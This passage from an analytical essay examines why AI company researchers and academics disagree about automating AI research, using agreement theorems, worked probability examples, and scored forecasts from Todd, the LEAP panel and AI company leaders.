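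The team charted 19 people's views on red lines, which are thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. Their views were divided. Several said that a precise threshold, such as a test score, is easy to enforce but may not match the danger. They also said that a vague one, such as "self-improvement", could cover ordinary software. Others worried about enforcement, or about setting a limit too early.

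### Company staff and academics

All seven company researchers said that colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and that these conversations were welcome at work. Academics often said they had given the idea little thought. One doctoral student said that people who raised it in universities risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people discussed it freely in Silicon Valley.

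Company researchers also mostly thought the path to automated research was clear, while academics' views varied more and several saw major obstacles. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and visible rather than explosive.

These comparisons involve very few people. The chart of views on the path includes six current company researchers and seven academics, so the pattern could have changed if two or three of them had answered differently. Evidence about other countries is weaker still. One professor in China had the impression that people there mostly thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies cared more about selling applications.

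### Why sharing information should reduce disagreement

In theory, two rational people who learn that they disagree have a reason to change their minds. If a well-informed colleague is less confident than you are, they may know something you don't. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

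Aumann (1976) turned this idea into a theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree*. It applies to two people with the same prior, meaning that they would give any claim the same probability if they had the same information. If they update on different evidence and their new probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

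The theorem doesn't explain how two people reach agreement. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that two people can do so by repeatedly telling each other their probabilities and revising them. This works if they share a prior and each has a finite number of possible pieces of information. They may repeat the same conflicting figures for many rounds before suddenly agreeing, because each repetition rules out some of the evidence the other might have had.

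Exchanging probabilities isn't always as good as exchanging evidence. If two people each toss a fair coin in secret and estimate the chance that the coins match, both will say 50%. They already agree, so they learn nothing from each other's estimates, although showing each other the coins would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare in their model, where a single exchange of probabilities usually leads to the same answer as sharing the evidence.

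Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall that neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe the result in Aumann's paper when they came across it in 1977. They also show that rational people could have any finite conversation, however strange, in the right circumstances. An observer therefore can't conclude that two researchers are irrational just because they keep disagreeing.

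### A worked example

Suppose Maya and Tom work at different developers, and both initially think there is a 30% chance (odds of 0.43) that AI will be able to do all of an AI researcher's work by 2030. Maya has seen an unreleased model run long experiments without help. This multiplies her odds by 4 and raises her probability to 63%. Tom has independent evidence that similar models still choose poor experiments, which halves his odds to 0.21 and lowers his probability to 18%.

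If they share their evidence, both should multiply the original odds by 4 and by ½:

0.43 × 4 × ½ = 0.86

This is a probability of 46%. It is higher than 40%, the average of their two estimates, because the combined evidence favours the claim.

They could also reach 46% without describing their evidence. If Maya knows that Tom started at 30% and is now at 18%, she can work out that his evidence halved the odds, and halve her own. Tom can use the change in Maya's estimate the same way.

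Now suppose that Tom started at 5% because he has always doubted predictions about AI.

| | Maya | Tom, starting at 30% | Tom, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Effect of own evidence on the odds | × 4 | × ½ | × ½ |
| Probability before they talk | 63% | 18% | 3% |
| Probability after sharing all evidence | 46% | 46% | 10% |

They now have the same evidence and have both reasoned correctly, but Maya is at 46% and Tom at 10%. More talking won't close the gap unless it gives one of them a reason to reconsider the starting point.

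If they exchange only probabilities, and each wrongly assumes that the other had the same starting point, the result is worse, because each mistakes the other's general outlook for evidence. Maya hears 3%, concludes that Tom has seen very strong evidence against the claim, and drops to 10%. Tom hears 63%, concludes that Maya has seen very strong evidence for it, and rises to 46%. They still disagree, but now Tom thinks the claim is more likely than Maya does.

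Philosophers have noticed a similar gap in the argument for agreement. Aumann justified assuming common priors by saying that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* objects that this shows at most that rational people have the same prior, not that they know what it is. Maya would need to know the prior to interpret Tom's 18%.

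Strong enough evidence makes the starting point matter less. If Maya and Tom saw evidence that multiplied the odds by 100, Maya would go from 30% to 98% and Tom from 5% to 84%. They would still differ, but both would think the claim very likely.

### What changes when someone moves

A researcher who changes employer can bring together evidence that two companies held separately. For example, if Tom joined Maya's company, he could explain what went wrong when his former employer's model chose its own experiments. Trade secret law limits how much he may say. He can more freely give a general opinion, such as that full automation by 2030 is unlikely, so his colleagues may hear his forecast but not his reasons.

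Colleagues can interpret the probability Tom gives better if they know him well. After a year of working with him, they may have learned that he is sceptical about nearly everything, or that he changes his mind only when an experiment gives him good reason to. Someone who hears his opinion at a conference doesn't know this. A researcher's move to a new employer can therefore help colleagues there judge his opinions, as well as giving them new information.

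But a move doesn't give people the same starting view. Tom and his colleagues can share their results, but if he began at 5% and they began at 30%, they should still expect to disagree. If they all agree soon after he arrives, they may have found strong evidence, or he may have stopped voicing his doubts.

When researchers change employer, their opinions can also look more independent than they are. If three former teammates reach the same conclusion at three different companies, they may be relying on much of the same evidence.

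### How people can agree without better evidence

Some participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" in AI tend to leave universities for frontier developers. This alone could make company staff agree with each other and disagree with academics. Suppose half of a group of 1,000 academics give some claim about rapid progress a 30% chance, and the other half give it 5%. If 100 of the believers and 20 of the sceptics take company jobs, the average is 26% among those who left and 16% among those who stayed, even though nobody has changed their estimate.

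People who change their minds may also leave. Yann LeCun left Meta to start a company with a different approach, so Meta lost a prominent critic of language models. When people leave together because they share an outlook, as Anthropic's founders did, the new company may begin with more agreement than the old one had.

Social pressure can have a similar effect. An employee who doubts that AI will soon do research may keep quiet in a company whose leaders often discuss it. Anonymity in the interviews should have made such doubts easier to admit. Academics face the opposite pressure. One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and said colleagues take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. A company researcher thought academics also feared losing funding if they took the idea of AI doing research seriously. These pressures may explain some of the agreement among academics.

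Many company staff also own shares that would gain value if investors expected AI to transform the economy. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to the story of AI's success. Some interviewees thought developers exaggerate because they need to impress investors, whereas academics need to satisfy reviewers. Even sincere staff can find optimistic evidence more convincing when their savings depend on AI's success.

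Former employees could help separate these explanations, because they have seen inside a frontier developer but are no longer under the same pressure from managers and colleagues. The four in the study had mixed views about how clear the path was, which fits the idea that working at a company encourages agreement. But people who doubt a company's plans may also be more likely to leave it, and four people are too few to tell.

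### The "San Francisco consensus"

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, calls the outlook shared by many leaders of AI companies "the San Francisco Consensus". His December 2025 essay *The San Francisco Consensus*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), lists three beliefs: larger models will keep bringing rapid progress, superintelligence will arrive within two to five years, and AI will bring unprecedented benefits. Schmidt had used the phrase since April, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025), and told an audience at Harvard that AI would be able to learn by itself within four years.

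The editors of the volume in which the essay appeared were more critical, complaining that debates about the future of AI tend to take place within "communities of like-minded people". Schmidt's phrase fits this complaint, since it refers to a place where people work together, invest in each other's companies and meet socially. Evidence spreads easily under those conditions, but shared assumptions can just as easily go unchallenged.

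The interviews suggest that the consensus was weaker among researchers than among their leaders. Only 12 of 21 thought current trends were enough, and participants disagreed widely about timing. But Schmidt was describing the leaders of AI development, and few of the 25 participants are likely to be among them.

A public statement in July 2026 gives a larger sample of company staff. *Pacing the Frontier*, which Clark reprinted, says that leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". It asks the US government to help develop the tools to slow progress across all developers if that becomes necessary. More than 1,200 employees signed it, as Fortune (2026) reported. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries:

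| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The list doesn't show how many people read the statement and decided not to sign. Google employs far more people than Anthropic, so the difference in their signatory numbers suggests that support varied a lot by company. Field points out that Anthropic and OpenAI formally endorsed the statement, which made it safer for their staff to sign. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous.

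The top of the list includes four people who lead research at their companies and have all worked at OpenAI: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Shengjia Zhao of Meta and John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab. They have since seen different internal evidence, so their agreement counts for more than one person's opinion, but they learned much of what they know about AI at OpenAI.

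Financial interest explains this statement less convincingly than it would an optimistic sales pitch, because the signatories are asking for a way to slow down their own industry. But claiming to be close to automating research also makes a company sound valuable.

### The insiders' reply

Company researchers respond to these suspicions by saying that they agree because they have seen more. One former employee told Field and colleagues that the main difference was "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". By this account, people inside the companies had seen so many objections proved false that they had learned to discount new ones.

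Insiders have evidence that others lack. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Anthropic's staff could see this increase before outsiders learned of it. Chan and colleagues also argue that much of the data needed to tell whether an intelligence explosion is likely will exist only inside the companies, including how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI that does research. An academic who doubts the idea for lack of evidence might change their mind after seeing such data.

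But past objections failed largely in public, so academics could also see that models had improved faster than critics expected. Some still thought the next step would be harder. Researchers differed in how much weight they gave that history. Watching it happen at work may make it more convincing without making it better evidence. People who joined a successful company have also had less chance to see confident predictions fail than academics who remember earlier disappointments in AI.

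*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. Perhaps learning about the subject makes people worry, or perhaps worried people are more likely to read about it.

Some academics have since come to take rapid progress seriously, as company staff do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) has 22 authors, including Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and university researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. They agree that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare, but they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. The divide between academics and company staff therefore isn't absolute, but the paper doesn't show how widely its view is shared, because people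 who disagreed wouldn't have signed it.

Outsiders could test insiders' claim to know better by scoring their forecasts. Researchers could also interview the same people before they join a frontier developer, a year afterwards, and again if they leave. If recruits already expected rapid progress, selection would explain much of the agreement. If they changed their minds after seeing particular results and kept their new views after leaving, evidence would explain it better. Field and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so they could record the divide but not how it arose.

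## How insiders' forecasts compared with what happened

Company staff say they expect rapid progress because they have seen more than other people. If that is the reason, their forecasts should also be more accurate. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that almost everyone had underestimated progress and that the leaders of AI companies had come closest. Better information could explain the leaders' accuracy, but anyone who habitually expected fast progress would also have done well in those 18 months.

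### Todd's scoring

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) started with his own March 2025 article, which gave a significant chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2030. AGI is roughly AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people. He added forecasts from an expert panel he joined in August 2025, a survey of AI researchers, statements by company leaders, and AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of very fast progress. He mostly compared the middle forecast with the result, or with progress so far if the deadline hadn't passed. For his own formal forecasts, he also checked whether the result fell within his range.

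| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
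| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | AI 2027: $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. Superforecasters are people with an excellent forecasting record, mostly on world politics. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests that when they said six months, people should have expected six to 18 months.

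The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

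Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. AI began to improve faster in 2024, but he often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. On the curve progress was following, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts became more accurate as a result.

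### Problems with the choice of forecasts

Todd scored many forecasts before they were due, which makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. If models reach 94% in September, a forecast of 32% for December is already known to be too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Todd accepts that his own median forecast of $225 billion for frontier companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) also checked its ten predictions for the year early, in mid-August, when a prediction that something would not happen in 2026 could be proved wrong but not yet right. One such prediction, that AI would probably not play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old, already looked wrong because Claude models had finished two Pokémon games by June.

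Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score was 72% when they made their predictions, and many expected it to be close to 90% by the end of 2025. It reached about 80%. They had expected a larger gain because developers tune their models to this test and because scores usually climb quickly once they start to rise. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds the result puzzling.

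A more serious objection is that benchmarks may be a poor measure of how AI performs on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside those companies. Estimates based on benchmarks, including an extrapolation that Todd had posted, were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the rate METR measured. If the lag stayed at 18 months, Todd's conclusion would still hold, with later dates, but Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. His benchmark figures are themselves estimates, converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

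Naam's criticism applies less to revenue, since customers pay for AI they expect to use. So the revenue forecasts are some of Todd's best evidence that people expected too little.

AI 2027, a very optimistic forecast, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Two of its creators, Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, graded it themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and revised that figure to about 75% in July. At those rates, a change they expected within six months took eight or nine. Experts on Todd's panel made a much larger error in the opposite direction on FrontierMath. In 2025 their median forecast was that AI would reach 75% by 2030, but models passed that score in little more than a year.

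### Disagreement within the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel Todd joined, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In 2025, the experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or give substantial help in solving one, by 2040. Their median estimate of the chance was 60%, but a quarter of them put it above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

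Many also gave wide ranges for their own forecasts. Murphy and colleagues combined the two kinds of uncertainty for each question:

total variance = average of each expert's own variance + variance of the experts' central forecasts

Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variance in the panel's forecasts, and the experts' own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. The split would be similar if one expert expected a score of 40% and another 60%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each expert's own variance would be 10², or 100. Their central forecasts would each be 10 points from the average, which would add another 100, so half of the total would come from disagreement. If the panel's experts had all adopted the same central forecast and kept their own ranges, the overall standard deviation would have fallen by only about 30%.

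Industry experts did not forecast noticeably faster progress than academics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, of which 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. The similarity between industry and academic forecasts seems to contradict the interviews by Field and colleagues, in which company researchers were more likely than academics to see a clear path to automated research.

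But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if all 20 had given higher forecasts than the other 56, the industry median would have risen only to about the 68th percentile of those 56 forecasts. With so few people, a difference of that size would be easy to miss. The result is good evidence against a general divide between industry and universities, but weak evidence about whether staff at frontier developers forecast differently.

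Some of LEAP's headline results should be read with care. The institute first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. It corrected the wording after readers pointed out that it had asked experts what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. The two questions differ because someone could be almost certain that 23% of the panel would choose it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that a summary of the fifth survey described superforecasters as more "bullish" about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment manages the superforecasters, so it has an interest in how people describe them.

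### Whether the groups have moved closer

In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. Participants used a scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages for people who answered both times:

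| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, mainly because superforecasters raised their estimates. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. These groups had access to the same published results, so more evidence doesn't guarantee agreement if people pay different amounts of attention to it.

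The experts showed some signs of agreement. The share who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. But individual estimates moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a full level and 11% lowering theirs by as much.

Longer-range forecasts remained very uncertain. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

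Forecasters in the spring survey also struggled to keep up with AI progress. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time took people about an hour and a half. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

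### What company leaders predicted

Panel members give probabilities for precisely defined questions, while company leaders usually make their forecasts in interviews, essays and posts, where the terms are looser. The Forecasting Research Institute collected several of the leaders' forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website covering well-known predictions, had graded others by September 2026.

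| Date | Who | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than "any single human by the end of 2025" | Missed |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman | "AGI will probably get developed" during Donald Trump's second term | Due by January 2029 |
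| January 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | Due by the end of 2027 |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest | Missed |
| May 2025 | Dario Amodei | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | Due by May 2030 |
| August 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI "in the next five to 10 years, possibly the lower end of that" | Due between 2030 and 2035 |

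The leaders' record looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger than in Todd's article. The ledger has settled five forecasts and counts only one as a success, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses were by Musk, Altman and Amodei. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, which was due in 2021.

The scorers disagree partly because they treat late successes differently. If a leader predicts something within six months and it happens after a year, the ledger records a miss, whereas Todd would call the forecast slightly too optimistic. Todd's approach better shows whether someone understands the pace of progress, but it is more forgiving, because a forecaster can keep postponing a prediction so that it never clearly fails. The ledger selects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most of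 what the same people say. Five settled forecasts are also too few to rank anyone.

The wording of forecasts also makes them hard to score. Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce, and companies did begin to use them in 2025, so a scorer with a looser definition could have counted his forecast as correct. The forum post *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* calls Amodei's forecast on code "dead wrong", which is fair for the date he gave.

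The leaders also disagree with one another. Hassabis's dates begin about three years after Amodei's, although both had early access to some of the best models.

### What sceptics predicted

Some prominent sceptics underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt predicted the kind of progress that followed, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Little more than a year later, OpenAI had announced AI solutions to a Millennium Prize Problem and hundreds of other open problems.

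In 2025, Marcus also argued in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* that Nobel-level science needs sound logic, causal reasoning and originality, and that AI had no firm grasp of any of them. The mathematical results are strong evidence against his view of AI's logic and originality. They are weaker evidence about its causal reasoning, which matters more in laboratory science, and about his observation that people still chose the research goals.

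Business forecasts went wrong too. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the predictions of Zitron, a widely read critic of the industry. In November 2024 Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and 30% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. But most of the revenue came from advertising, so the figures are clearer evidence against Zitron's claim about Meta than against his doubts about AI.

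One forecast by Yann LeCun is harder to judge. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that something else would replace the current language-model approach in three to five years, so it can't be scored until 2028 at the earliest. Even then, anyone scoring it would have to decide whether a reasoning model trained largely by reinforcement learning is still the same approach.

### Capabilities and their effects on society

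Most of the forecasts that have proved too slow are about what models can do or how much companies earn. Todd and most other forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. The median LEAP expert predicted that white-collar employment in the United States would grow by 2% between 2025 and 2030, well below the earlier trend of 6.8% but far from the mass unemployment that Amodei warned of. It is too early to check either forecast.

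Someone who predicts benchmark scores well may still predict AI's effect on jobs poorly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Staff at a frontier developer may know a great deal about their next model without knowing how quickly hospitals or law firms will adopt it.

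*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) also distinguishes the direction of change from its speed and scale. People who predicted that AI would do more and more of its own research were right about the direction. That is only weak evidence for their claim that AI will soon transform society, because a much slower or smaller change would have looked similar so far.

In summer 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the possible benefits of rapid AI progress. The forecasts in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* include a ten-year jump in life expectancy. Some of these questions will take decades to settle, so nobody can yet say which kind of expert predicts them better.

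### Three explanations for a good record

Any of three things could give insiders a good forecasting record in a period of fast progress: private information, a better model of how progress works, or a tendency to expect fast progress whatever the evidence. Some insiders may have taken their jobs because they already had that tendency.

The Brier score, a common way to grade probabilities, shows why. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability someone gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose Priya and Leo each answer ten questions about whether AI will reach some target on time. Priya always expects fast progress and answers 95% to all ten. Leo studies each question and gives 90% to eight of them and 30% to the two he doubts.

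| What happens | Priya's score | Leo's score |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches all ten targets | 0.003 | 0.11 |
| AI misses the two that Leo doubted | 0.18 | 0.03 |

If AI reaches every target, Priya looks like the better forecaster, even though she didn't distinguish between the questions. Adding more questions from the same 18 months wouldn't help much if progress on most of them has the same cause, such as better reinforcement learning.

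There is some evidence for each explanation. The clearest evidence for private information comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, already above the median forecast people had made for the end of 2025. Forecasts made after the announcement were much higher. Anyone at OpenAI who had seen the score earlier could have beaten the other forecasters without understanding progress any better, but would have lost that advantage when OpenAI announced it.

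Todd's improvement fits the second explanation, since he says he did better after changing how he extrapolated from trends. But he had also raised his expectations just before another year of fast progress, which would have helped him even if his reasoning had been poor. The overestimates on SWE-bench Verified and in AI 2027 suggest that some forecasters lean towards predicting fast progress, although AI 2027 underestimated revenue, so it didn't exaggerate everything.

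Forecasts about other technologies can help show whether forecasters tend to misjudge technological progress in general. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Their errors on AI therefore didn't come from a belief that all technology moves slowly. Nobody has published a similar comparison for staff of frontier developers.

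In a 2016 survey, 352 AI experts predicted when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts six predictions that were too early, six that were too late, and only one result outside the experts' 90% ranges. The errors did not lean either way, and the ranges performed about as they should. A similar record for company staff, covering both fast and slow areas of progress, would be much more convincing than a run of correct predictions that AI would improve quickly.

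A test of the three explanations would need questions on which they lead to different results:

| Test | Private information | Better model of progress | Leaning towards fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own employer's models compared with rivals' | More accurate about the employer's | Equally accurate | Equally high forecasts |
| Areas where progress turns out slow | Accurate if the person has seen the results | Usually accurate | Too high |
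| After an unpublished result comes out | Advantage disappears | Advantage remains | No change in forecasts |
| Months after leaving the company | Advantage fades | Advantage remains | Good record only while progress is fast |

Researchers could best detect a bias in insiders' forecasts in areas where progress turns out to be slow, but they can't know in advance which areas those will be. They would therefore need many questions on different subjects and time scales. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) gives an idea of how many. The tournament began with 111 questions that ran from six months to more than six years, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023.

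Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems match or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, though researchers still need to learn how well they do on other kinds. Researchers could use such a system as a control by giving it only public information and comparing its forecasts with those of company staff. If staff did no better, there would be little sign that they had useful private knowledge. If they did better only on questions about their own employer, private information would be the likely reason.

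Staff would have to submit their forecasts in confidence, because a prediction about an unreleased model could reveal a secret. The organizers could keep the answers sealed until the deadline and then publish only the scores. People who change employer would be especially useful participants. If a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic had relied on private information, their forecasts about OpenAI should get worse within months and their forecasts about Anthropic should improve. A better understanding of progress, or a habit of expecting fast progress, would affect their forecasts about both companies in the same way before and after the move.
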